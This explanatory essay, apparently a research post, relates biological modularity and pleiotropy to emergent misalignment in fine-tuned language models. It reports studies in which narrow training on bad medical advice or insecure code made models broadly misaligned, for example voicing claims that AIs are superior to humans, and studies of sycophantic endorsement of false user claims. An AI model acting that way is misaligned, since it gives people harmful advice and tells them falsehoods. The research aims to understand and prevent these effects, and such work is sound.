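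Selection had changed the usual relationship between shape and size in the flies. *Searching for answers to a century old biological question* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2015) reports that after the team stopped selecting, the relationship returned to normal in just 15 generations.

One possible reason for the reversal is that the new proportions were bad for flying or courtship. A second set of lines makes this unlikely. Bolstad and colleagues had selected these for a longer or shorter vein at every wing size, without selecting on how vein length changes with wing size. In seven generations, the average vein became about 8.5% longer or 6.5% shorter, which took the wings further from their original shape than the other experiment had. Over the next 16 generations without selection, the lines moved back by less than 0.15% per generation, so the unusual proportions apparently did the flies little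 harm in the laboratory. Another possible reason is that selection had only brought together genes that are inherited separately, and random mating then mixed them again. The team estimated that this could explain at most about a fifth of the reversal on average, though with a wide margin of error.

They concluded that the genes behind the new relationship probably also harmed other, unmeasured traits, so natural selection removed them. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, have since found evidence for such an effect. They counted 91,632 offspring of 2,110 flies and found that males with unusual wing shapes left fewer offspring, even in a benign laboratory where wing shape itself should hardly matter. Selection was also strongest on the aspects of shape that vary most, as expected if unusual wings are only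 a sign of harmful effects on other traits. Flies that lacked whole cross-veins had no detectable disadvantage, although there were only 29 of them.

*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* proposes instead that selection acts mainly on wing size and affects shape indirectly. This explanation seems less able to account for the reversal, because Bolstad and colleagues designed their breeding scheme to leave average wing size unchanged.

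The new relationship may also have been less complete than it looked. The responses were erratic from one generation to the next, even in the unselected control lines. When the researchers starved larvae from the selected lines to produce very small adults, the evolved difference between the two kinds of line was only 0.02, compared with 0.27 otherwise. Dreyer et al. (2016) therefore object that the new scaling did not hold across the full range of body sizes, as natural scaling has to. Breeding had changed the trait under the conditions used for selection, but the old relationship remained under other conditions. Models have a similar problem when a narrow change holds on the standard test questions but not with a different prompt.

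### A model that gives only bad medical advice

Soligo and colleagues asked whether a model can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. Their task was giving bad medical advice, and they mainly used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

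The researchers first tried adding good advice on subjects other than medicine to the training data. When one example in six was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. Reducing the share to about one in twelve prevented this, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

They then added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta)$$

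The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next piece of text differ from the original model's. The team calculated it only on questions and answers outside medicine. This term acts roughly like stabilizing selection on the traits in *x*. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

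With a smaller penalty (a lower λ), some models also gave no misaligned answers on the standard test, but broad misalignment appeared when the team multiplied the learned weight change by a constant. These models had learned the general tendency, but slightly too weakly for it to affect their behavior. With a larger penalty, multiplying the change did not produce broad misalignment. A score of zero on a behavioral test can therefore mean either that a change is narrow or that its broad part is too weak to detect.

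A narrow solution exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared three pairs of narrow and general solutions. Each pair used a different kind of trainable addition at one layer: a single direction added to the activations, a rank-1 adapter, or a rank-32 adapter.

Their measure of efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and even then the loss was higher than that of the general solutions. To measure stability, they mixed noise into the learned parameters *x*:

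$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*, and ε sets how much of the result is noise. For any given ε, the loss rose more in the narrow solutions than in the general ones. The general solution also had a larger effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text of the kind used in its original training. Soligo and colleagues add that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they have not tested whether they can predict how a model will generalize.

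From the two-weight example, we would expect the larger change in the weights but not the higher loss, because the narrow solution there requires a larger change but reaches the same loss. Part of the gap may come from the training setup. The general solution was trained only to minimize the medical loss, while the narrow one also had to satisfy the penalty, so we would expect it to do somewhat worse on the medical examples. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, found a similar drop in capability across seven methods of limiting spread, though a simple KL penalty did better than more sophisticated methods.

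Gradients at the start of training suggest that a behavior is much easier to change alone. In Nadaf's study, the first training step on insecure code had a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient of his misalignment margin. If the gradient of the loss overlaps as little, removing the overlap would leave 1 − 0.02² of the progress, or 99.96%. His data were code instead of medical advice, and small overlaps can add up over hundreds of steps. The gradients can also become more similar during training, as they did in the Mistral model that Reddy and colleagues studied. An estimate of conditional evolvability from the original model could therefore be far too high, and a method that corrects the gradient would have to recalculate the overlap during training.

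### What happened without the penalty

Soligo and colleagues then removed the penalty and kept training the narrowly misaligned models on the bad medical advice, and the models became broadly misaligned. When they instead added the penalty to the training of a model that was already broadly misaligned, its misalignment eventually became narrow.

This looks a lot like the fly experiment. In both cases, researchers worked hard to produce an unusual combination of traits and lost it soon after they stopped protecting it. Bolstad and colleagues stopped selecting for the new wing proportions altogether, and the flies' wings returned to their original proportions. Soligo and colleagues, however, kept training their models to give bad medical advice and removed only the penalty that kept the models' other behavior from changing. The models then became broadly misaligned, which they had never been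 before, instead of going back to being well-behaved assistants.

The causes probably differ too. Natural selection acts continuously on a fly population, and it most likely reversed the change because the change harmed other traits. A model's weights change only during training, so the narrow solution would have stayed if the team had stopped training completely. It changed because moving in the general direction could still reduce the loss on the medical examples. In the breeder's example, this is like continuing to select on the first trait but no longer selecting against the second, which then rises as a correlated response. The butterflies are a closer match than the flies, since selecting on one eyespot changes them all, and two eyespots diverge only when the breeder deliberately selects for a difference.

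A closer equivalent of the fly experiment would be to continue training a narrowly misaligned model on ordinary, harmless text. If the narrow solution interferes with other abilities, this training should gradually remove it. However, the measurements of Soligo and colleagues suggest that the general solution would fade first, because it disturbs the model's predictions for ordinary text more than the narrow one does. Anyone trying this would have to match response lengths across the datasets to avoid the artifact that *An Emergent Mirage* reports.

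### A rule with a condition is harder to learn

A simpler explanation, which has nothing to do with misalignment, is that a general rule is easier to learn than a conditional one. "Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical, and otherwise behave normally", which requires the model to learn the condition as well. People who fine-tune models often find that it takes less data to change a model's general manner than to teach it a habit that depends on a password. On this view, the same would be true of any habit, good or bad.

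It is less obvious why the shorter rule should fit the medical examples *better*, when every one of them is medical and the condition is always met. One hypothesis from the team is that the training loss punishes rare mistakes very heavily. Suppose a model with the unconditional rule gives every bad answer a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model with the conditional rule gives the bad answer a probability of 0.99 on 98% of the questions, but on the other 2% it fails to recognize the question as medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is

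$$-0.98 \ln 0.99 - 0.02 \ln 0.001 \approx 0.15$$

This is almost three times as high, even though the conditional model gives the bad answers a higher probability on average (0.97).

The hypothesis predicts that a narrowly misaligned model should be less confident in its bad advice on questions that are less clearly medical, which researchers could check. Models may be very good at recognizing medical questions, but some questions are borderline. Jaw pain, for example, might call for a doctor or a dentist. If dental advice falls outside the condition, a well-calibrated model should hedge a little on such a question rather than simply treat it as medical.

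One could test whether this pattern is specific to misalignment by teaching one model a harmless habit, such as answering in rhyme, only for medical questions, and teaching another the same habit for all questions. If the unconditional habit is more efficient and more stable by about the same margin as broad misalignment is over narrow misalignment, then training favors broad misalignment mostly because it favors rules without conditions.

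Even then, the objection would explain only how the same behavior spreads to more subjects, as when training on bad medical advice leads to bad financial advice. It would not explain why the same training makes a model output claims that women should support men as leaders, or that AIs are superior to humans. For that to happen, bad advice and these opinions must already be linked in the original model, and dropping a condition doesn't explain why they are.

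### Adapter rank

How separable two behaviors are also depends on which weights training can change. Suppose the second weight in the two-weight example is frozen. The gradients of the two behaviors shrink to 1 and 0.8, both along the first weight, so their correlation is now 1 and every increase in behavior 1 raises behavior 2. A narrow change that was slow when both weights could move is now impossible. A low-rank adapter restricts the possible changes in a more complicated way, but it could similarly leave training with no way to learn the narrow task except through something that many behaviors share.

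Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested a version of this idea at FAR.AI. His hypothesis, similar to the one Drake and Eberstadt suggested later, was that training a restricted adapter amplifies a bad character the model already has. Misalignment should then peak at an intermediate adapter size, because a very small adapter would learn too little to cause misalignment and a very large one could learn the skill directly. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code with 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. As the rank increased, the loss on held-out code fell steadily, while average misalignment rose to a peak at around rank 50 and then fell.

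This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. The misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the pattern came from two questions, about the model's wish and about making a quick buck. The questions about gender roles and the husband showed different patterns. Two technical problems could also have lowered the rate at high ranks. Cundy had to store the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192, and models that had learned the task better answered more often in code, which the judge tends to rate as incoherent, so those answers did not count as misaligned. Even so, some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts almost none.

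In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment on the general-purpose version of the same model, misalignment was instead highest at rank 1 and already low at rank 64, close to the rank where Cundy found the most misalignment. In both studies, insecure code caused less misalignment when training was less restricted. Their results differ for very small adapters, and a rate of 2% on a few questions is too low to settle the difference. Drake and Eberstadt's result for bad medical advice also shows that giving a model enough room to learn a narrow skill separately does not guarantee that it will.

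## Measuring modularity in a trained model

Conditional evolvability describes how far one behavior can change while certain others stay fixed, whereas modularity describes how a model's behaviors as a whole are grouped. In a modular model, a change to one behavior would often affect others in its group but seldom those outside it. A developer who knew the groups could concentrate testing on the one that contains the training task.

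### Working together and changing together

Biologists use "modularity" in two senses, which Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026) define separately in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*. An organism is functionally modular if distinct units, such as protein complexes or organs, do different jobs. It is variationally modular if most mutations affect only a few of its important traits. The two often coincide, as when a protein has its own job and its own gene. But organs don't have their own parts of the genome, so a single mutation in *CFTR*, for instance, can damage both the lungs and the ducts that carry sperm.

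Fine-tuning alters weights, so its side effects depend on variational modularity. A language model could have one group of neurons for medical facts and another for code. Training on insecure code could still change its medical advice if both groups respond to the same persona directions.

Two behaviors can also share all their parts and still change separately. Suppose both depend on the same two weights, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). This model has no functional modularity, because each weight affects both behaviors. But the inner product of the gradients is 1 − 1 = 0, so a small step of gradient descent that raises the first behavior does not change the second.

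*Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* states that traits that work together in organisms tend to vary together, but that observing these variational modules does not explain what causes them. *Approaches to Macroevolution* says that how the different kinds of module map onto one another is still debated.

In the human brain, they seem to match fairly well. In *The human brain's network architecture is genetically encoded by modular pleiotropy*, Bertolero, Blevins and colleagues (2019) combined gene activity from six donated brains with scans and DNA from 895 young adults. For each group of closely connected brain regions, a mostly separate set of genes statistically accounted for the connections. The exceptions were hubs, regions that connect several groups, where the relevant genes came from several sets. *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early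 Embryogenesis* suggests a similar arrangement in worm embryos, where a few highly pleiotropic genes connect most of the major modules. If language models are organized this way, most small changes would have local effects and a few would have broad ones, so the average effect of many changes would poorly predict the effect of changing a hub.

### A score for a table of effects

Geneticists measure variational modularity by drawing a network that links each gene to the traits it affects, then looking for groups of genes and traits with many links within them and few between them. Zhi Wang, Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang did this in 2010 for yeast, nematodes and mice, and found more modularity than chance would produce.

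They used a score from Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, which adapts an older measure to networks whose links only run between two kinds of node:

$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i d_j}{m}\right)\delta(g_i, h_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if gene *i* affects trait *j* and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the total number of links. Gene *i* has $k_i$ links and trait *j* has $d_j$, so $k_i d_j/m$ is the number of links we would expect between them if links were placed at random. The last term is 1 if the gene and the trait are in the same module and 0 otherwise. *Q* is the share of links that lie within modules, minus the share expected by chance. The modules are the grouping that gives the highest *Q*. As Barber notes, checking every possible grouping is generally impractical, so researchers use algorithms that find a good one.

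To apply the score to fine-tuning, we can put datasets in place of genes and behaviors in place of traits. This is a construction by analogy, and nobody appears to have published it for emergent misalignment. Suppose datasets A and B each increase deception and power-seeking, while datasets C and D each increase sycophancy and overconfidence. There are eight links, and every dataset and every behavior has two of them, so the expected number for any pair is 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5. Each of the eight pairs within the two modules contributes 1 − 0.5, which gives

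$$Q = \frac{8 \times 0.5}{8} = 0.5$$

If every dataset instead affects every behavior, there are 16 links, and the expected number of links between any dataset and any behavior is 4 × 4 / 16 = 1. Each pair then contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so *Q* is 0 however we choose the modules.

| Pattern among four datasets and four behaviors | Links | Highest *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset affects one behavior of its own | 4 | 0.75 |
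| Two separate blocks | 8 | 0.5 |
| Two blocks with one link between them | 9 | 0.40 |
| Every dataset affects every behavior | 16 | 0 |

The score depends on the number of links and modules as well as on how cleanly the modules separate, so raw scores from different tables are hard to compare. To deal with this, biologists rewire the network by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their ends, which scrambles the pattern but leaves every gene and every trait with as many links as before. Then they check how often a rewired network scores as high as the real one.

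Alzoubi and colleagues compared the modularity scores of their simulated metabolic networks with those of rewired versions. The original networks scored only 0.235 for *E. coli* and 0.197 for yeast, but none of 10,000 rewired versions of either network scored as high. The original scores were 9.1 and 4.9 standard deviations above the rewired averages.

The four-by-four example shows the opposite problem. Its two-block table has a higher raw score than either of those networks, but there are only 90 ways to arrange the links with two per row and two per column, and 18 of them form two perfect blocks and get the same score. Chance alone would therefore produce this score a fifth of the time. The score is exactly two standard deviations above the average of the 90, so it would look significant to anyone who didn't count the ties. Four datasets are too few to demonstrate modularity, even when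 they form perfect blocks.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 failure modes on up to 32 datasets for each model, and their results would make a much more useful table. Rewiring seems especially suitable here because it holds constant how many failure modes each dataset causes and how often each failure mode emerges. Any modularity beyond chance would then have to come from particular datasets affecting particular behaviors. There should be little such modularity if a single bad persona caused all the damage, whereas several personas with different habits should produce blocks in the table.

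However, near-copies would distort the result. Different versions of one dataset would form a block simply because they resemble each other, and so would two overlapping tests of the same behavior. Rewiring does not correct for either problem.

Biologists have also measured modularity directly from a network's weights. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* describes simulated networks that evolved by mutation and selection. The study linked a weight to an output if mutating the weight changed that output enough for selection to act on the change. At the 5% significance level, 1,296 of the 1,368 networks were more modular than random networks with the same density of links, compared with about 68 expected by chance. This shows that the method works on weights, but it doesn't show that trained language models are modular, because these networks did not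 learn by gradient descent.

### Yeast close to home and far away

A table of effects includes only the conditions tested, and a mutation that looks modular in one environment may not in another. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, studied 292 yeast mutants that had evolved where glucose was scarce, most with a single helpful mutation. Each mutant carried a DNA barcode, so the team could grow them all together and calculate from the barcode counts how quickly each one increased or declined relative to its ancestor. They did this in 45 environments, of which 25 were nearly the same as the original and 20 differed more strongly, for instance through added salt or longer gaps between supplies of fresh food.

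The team did not measure any traits of the cells. They inferred how many traits would be needed to explain the pattern of growth, using the model

$$f_{ij} = \sum_k p_{ik}\, e_{kj}$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the fitness of mutant *i* in environment *j*, $p_{ik}$ is the mutant's effect on inferred trait *k*, and $e_{kj}$ is how much that trait matters in that environment. Suppose two mutants both change trait 1 by 1, but one changes trait 2 by 2 and the other by −2. If the weights on the two traits at home are 1 and 0.01, the mutants have nearly equal fitness, 1.02 and 0.98. In an environment with weights of 0.2 and 1, their fitness is 2.2 and −1.8. The difference was there all along, but at home it hardly mattered.

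The real yeast showed much the same pattern. Mutations in the genes *PDE2* and *GPB2*, which both restrain the same signaling pathway, gave similar advantages in the original environment. In high salt, the *PDE2* mutants did very badly, but the *GPB2* mutants did not.

Across the 25 similar environments, eight inferred traits captured all the variation distinguishable from noise. The largest explained 95% of it, and the smallest three together explained 1.1%. But when the yeast received fresh food every six days instead of every two, adding those three traits raised the share of variation the model could predict from 25% to 46%. Kinsler and colleagues call mutations with this pattern locally modular and globally pleiotropic.

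This could mean either that more traits matter far from the home environment or that different ones do. *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments* (Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities with about 4,000 mutants. The researchers made roughly the same 20 small changes to each of three quite different environments. The number of traits that mattered stayed small in all three, but the traits only partly overlapped from one environment to another.

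This suggests that testing a fine-tuned model on one unfamiliar set of questions isn't enough, because each set may expose a different side effect. A few sets that differ from each other should reveal more than many variations on one. Distance from the training data also doesn't reliably predict where problems will appear. The yeast's hidden effects appeared in conditions very different from those it evolved in, but GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code behaved worse when the prompt looked more like the training requests. A sensible set of tests would therefore include prompts both close to the training data and far from it, in several formats.

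More hopefully, the yeast study also found that small differences between mutants in environments similar to home predicted large differences in very different ones. The team used 60 mutants to learn how much each inferred trait mattered in a new environment, then predicted the fitness of the other 232 there. Across the 20 very different environments, the predictions explained between 29% and 95% of the variation. In high salt they explained 72%, whereas a model with only the largest trait, which is essentially average fitness at home, did worse than guessing the mean.

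A developer could try the same with fine-tuned models by testing a few dozen of them thoroughly, then using slight variations of a quick test to predict how each new model would behave in other settings. The yeast method depended on very precise measurements and on many slightly different environments, and its predictions got worse with fewer environments. To get enough precision, a developer would probably need log-probabilities, like those Nadaf used, instead of rates of bad answers.

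### Weights that two behaviors share

Tables of effects can show that behaviors change together, but not which part of the model links them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for the link in individual weights. They studied factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim because the user seems to believe it, when it would otherwise reject the claim. They suspected that this is closely related to a useful behavior, revising an answer when a reliable source contradicts it.

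Adopting a user's suggested answer and adopting one from a trusted source go together across models. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because some models are generally less likely to change their answers.

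To test for a causal link, the team turned to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much each weight *w* contributed to 512 sycophantic answers, using the approximate change in the loss ℓ if that weight became zero:

$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

The score is the same first-order forecast that applies to a training step, except that the step sets one weight to zero. From billions of weights, the researchers excluded those that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained to zero. In the Llama model, the share of answers that gave in to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model left the share at 57.4%.

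Changing these weights also weakened the useful behavior, although no examples of it were used to choose them. When the Llama model was wrong, a correction from a reliable source raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14 before the change but by only 2.86 after it. This is causal evidence that some of the same weights support both behaviors, and the experiment closely resembles a geneticist's test for pleiotropy.

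Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection from scratch, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were also in the original sycophancy selection. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new random seeds and newly sampled examples reproduced 70% to 85% of its weights, so that is the most overlap one could reasonably expect. Sycophancy and following a reliable source therefore share somewhat less than half as many weights as two runs for the same behavior. A selection based on retrieving facts overlapped far less with the sycophancy selection.

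The overlap is correlational because it compares two lists of estimates, and it doesn't show how separable the behaviors are. Zeroing only the weights that are on the sycophancy list and not on the other would measure something close to conditional evolvability. Sycophancy might fall while useful updating stayed intact, or the shared third of the weights might account for most of the sycophancy. The survival of other abilities is weaker evidence of modularity than it seems, since the team deliberately protected weights that mattered for those abilities.

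The intervention had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a user's poem too much or validating a user's moral views too readily. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the term "sycophancy" may cover behaviors with different causes. If so, a table with a single column for sycophancy would hide a boundary between modules.

### Attention heads in misaligned models

In another October study, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether different bad datasets cause misalignment through the same parts of a model. They fine-tuned three copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then examined the attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones.

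For each copy, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They then inserted the fine-tuned output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far it moved the activations toward that direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five by this measure in all three copies. If each copy's top five were chosen at random, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. But some heads may be well placed to influence that part of the model after any fine-tuning. The ranking alone is therefore correlational evidence, and it would mean less if fine-tuning on harmless data produced the same top heads.

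Haseeb and Tahir next tested whether the top five heads in each fine-tuned model caused its misaligned answers. While the model wrote its answers, they replaced the output of those heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
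|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A few heads account for much of the misalignment in the financial and sports models. The medical result is less clear because random replacements also reduced misalignment somewhat. The 95% interval for the remaining difference runs from about 2 to 20 percentage points. All these figures come from nine test prompts with 16 answers each.

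A shared head may work differently in each model, and Haseeb and Tahir note that other researchers have found substantial overlap between the components behind quite different tasks. They therefore moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. The transplanted outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers. The heads' functions therefore seem partly interchangeable across the three models.

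This result is compatible with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that different bad datasets move a model in mostly different directions. One attention head can write in many directions, so two models can rely on the same head and still have different persona directions. The studies also used models of very different sizes, which may explain some of the difference. If shared heads are common, financial and medical training would have similar side effects because both act through the same few components, which resemble the hubs in the brain network.

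### Dividing a network without naming a behavior

Both of these methods start from a behavior that someone has already thought to measure. Others look for modules in the weights first.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures modularity by treating a network as a graph. Neurons are the points, and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm divides the neurons into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions.

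This shows that training gives the wiring some structure, but it is only correlational evidence about what the groups do. A group might have one clear function, several functions or none. To establish cause, researchers have to disable a group and see which behaviors change. That would show what the group contributes to the finished model, but fine-tuning might still affect several groups at once. Language models pose a further difficulty because components with no direct connection can still influence each other through the shared activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

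Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the neurons. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece is a rank-1 matrix, the same form as the smallest low-rank adapter. For every input, the method estimates how much each piece matters. It then removes random amounts of the pieces it rated unimportant and checks that the network's output stays nearly the same. Training favors solutions that use few pieces for any one input. The method worked well at recovering the mechanisms of toy models when researchers already knew what those mechanisms were.

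The method tests its ratings by removing pieces, so the ratings are evidence of cause, at least on the inputs used. A piece that matters only for medical questions would be a functional module. Whether it is also a variational module depends on how fine-tuning affects it. The narrowly and broadly misaligned medical models that Soligo and colleagues trained would make a good test. If fine-tuning changes the model piece by piece, the narrow model should differ from the original mainly in pieces used for medical questions, and the broad model mainly in pieces used for many kinds of questions.

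## How evolution produces separable traits

Many organisms have traits that can change separately, although natural selection does not directly favor this modularity. The loss in ordinary training does not directly favor it either. Biologists have proposed several causes of modularity, each of which works only under certain conditions. They have tested most of these by evolving small simulated networks.

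### The benefit goes to later generations

In 1996, Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg explained why separable traits make adaptation easier. Selection has already tuned most of an organism's traits, so a mutation that improves one is likely to harm any others it affects. If each side effect has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, a mutation with two side effects has an 81% chance of causing none, but a mutation with 20 has only a 12% chance. If each gene mostly affects traits that serve the same function, evolution can improve one function without harming the others.

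This explains why modularity is useful, but not how it evolves. Zhang uses the term "pleiotropy modifier" for a mutation that changes the pleiotropy of future mutations. A modifier helps only descendants that acquire another mutation it acts on. Suppose that one animal in 100,000 carries a mutation whose side effects the modifier would remove, and that these side effects reduce the animal's number of offspring by 10%. The modifier's average advantage is then 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. Chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than about $1/N_e$, where $N_e$ is the effective population size. For vertebrates this threshold is roughly one in 100,000, so the modifier would spread or disappear mostly by chance. In yeast, where $N_e$ is around ten million, selection could favor it.

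Because this kind of selection is weak, biologists have looked for other causes of modularity. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a 2009 simulation study, sorts the explanations into those in which modularity is itself advantageous and those in which it is a side effect of how evolution proceeds.

### Goals that share subproblems

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when the same subproblems keep recurring in the environment in new combinations. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks on a computer. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study of the same kind, describes the circuits. A string of bits encodes the wiring of simple logic gates, and a circuit's fitness is the share of all possible inputs for which it gives the right output. One goal is to check whether exactly one of two inputs is on, do the same for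 another pair, and report whether either check succeeded. When the goal changes, the last step might switch from "either" to "both" and back, while the two checks stay the same.

When the goals changed, the networks evolved a module for each subproblem, and after each switch they only had to rewire the connections between modules. The circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular, even though the goal could be divided into parts. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modularity under a constant goal, because it evolves connections across modules that increase fitness.

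Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An even smaller example shows why the goals have to share a structure. Suppose a network turns two inputs into two outputs using four connection strengths:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a_{11} & a_{12} \\ a_{21} & a_{22} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

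If the only goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), many networks succeed, including one in which all four strengths are 0.5. If a second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), the only network that meets both goals has $a_{11} = a_{22} = 1$ and no cross-connections, so it consists of two separate modules. But if the second goal is instead to turn (1, −1) into (0, 0), the only solution is the network with 0.5 everywhere, which has no modules. Changing goals therefore favor modules only when the goals can all be split into the same subproblems.

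Some evidence from nature supports this, since bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks. This is a correlation, and nobody knows how many natural environments change by recombining the same subproblems. Simulations don't always show the effect. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, where hosts and parasites continually change each other's targets, modularity did not increase under any settings tried, even when only half of the traits were involved in the contest.

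Modules can also evolve without changes in goals if one genotype must produce several patterns of gene activity, as in the different organs of a body. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, the networks had to gain a new activity pattern while keeping an old one, and modules helped keep the two from interfering with each other. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that selection for a second pattern raised a normalized modularity score from about −0.2 to 2.5, with larger increases in networks that had fewer connections.

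### A cost on connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether selection to reduce the resources used to build and maintain connections could produce modules as a by-product. This explanation requires neither changing goals nor several activity patterns. The best evidence for this selection pressure comes from blood vessels and nervous systems, where evolution seems to have kept the total length of connections short.

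They evolved networks that receive an eight-pixel image, with four pixels on each side. Each network had to decide whether both sides contained an "object", meaning one of certain patterns, and its score was the share of all 256 images it classified correctly. In 50 runs, selection favored only a high score. In another 50, it also favored a low connection cost, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, though the cost counted only 25% of the time. They compared the results after 25,000 generations. They also took networks with perfect scores and changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse.

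| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores existed throughout the range, so selection on performance alone would not favor modular ones. But the perfect-scoring networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Changing goals, at their most effective, produced about as much modularity as the connection cost did, and the two together produced more than either alone.

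Modularity may not account for all of the large difference in adaptation speed. The connection cost still applied after the task changed, and the networks evolved under it also had fewer connections to adjust. The task also suited modular networks, because a network can examine the left and right halves separately. On a task that required information from all the pixels, the cost still increased modularity, but by less. It is also unclear how far the result applies to genes, because they are not connected by wires. Clune and colleagues suggest that adding regulators to a gene may become difficult once the nearby binding sites on the DNA are full, but they leave this to future work.

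A connection cost can also lead networks to evolve a hierarchy, with modules inside larger modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that networks evolved this structure on hierarchical tasks only when the cost was present. The hierarchy made adaptation faster even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

Whether modularity evolves also depends on how mutations change the strength of connections. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.01. If mutations multiply it by random numbers close to 1, it will stay near zero for a long time, but if they add random amounts of around 0.1, it will soon be much larger. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* finds that under modular goals, networks become modular if mutations multiply connection strengths but not if they add to them. It describes multiplication as the better model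 of biological mutations. Fine-tuning adds to weights, but its steps are not random, so the result may not carry over. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) quotes an earlier conclusion, consistent with these findings, that modularity seems to need both a mutational process that favors it and selection that can reinforce it.

### Correlations that record past selection

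Selection can also tie traits together. In the simulations of *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, the optimal values of two traits changed over many generations. New mutations came to have correlated effects on the two traits when these values changed together, but not when they changed independently. Epistasis, or interaction between genes, makes this possible. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) note that it lets the same version of a gene move two traits in the same direction, in opposite directions, or not jointly at all.

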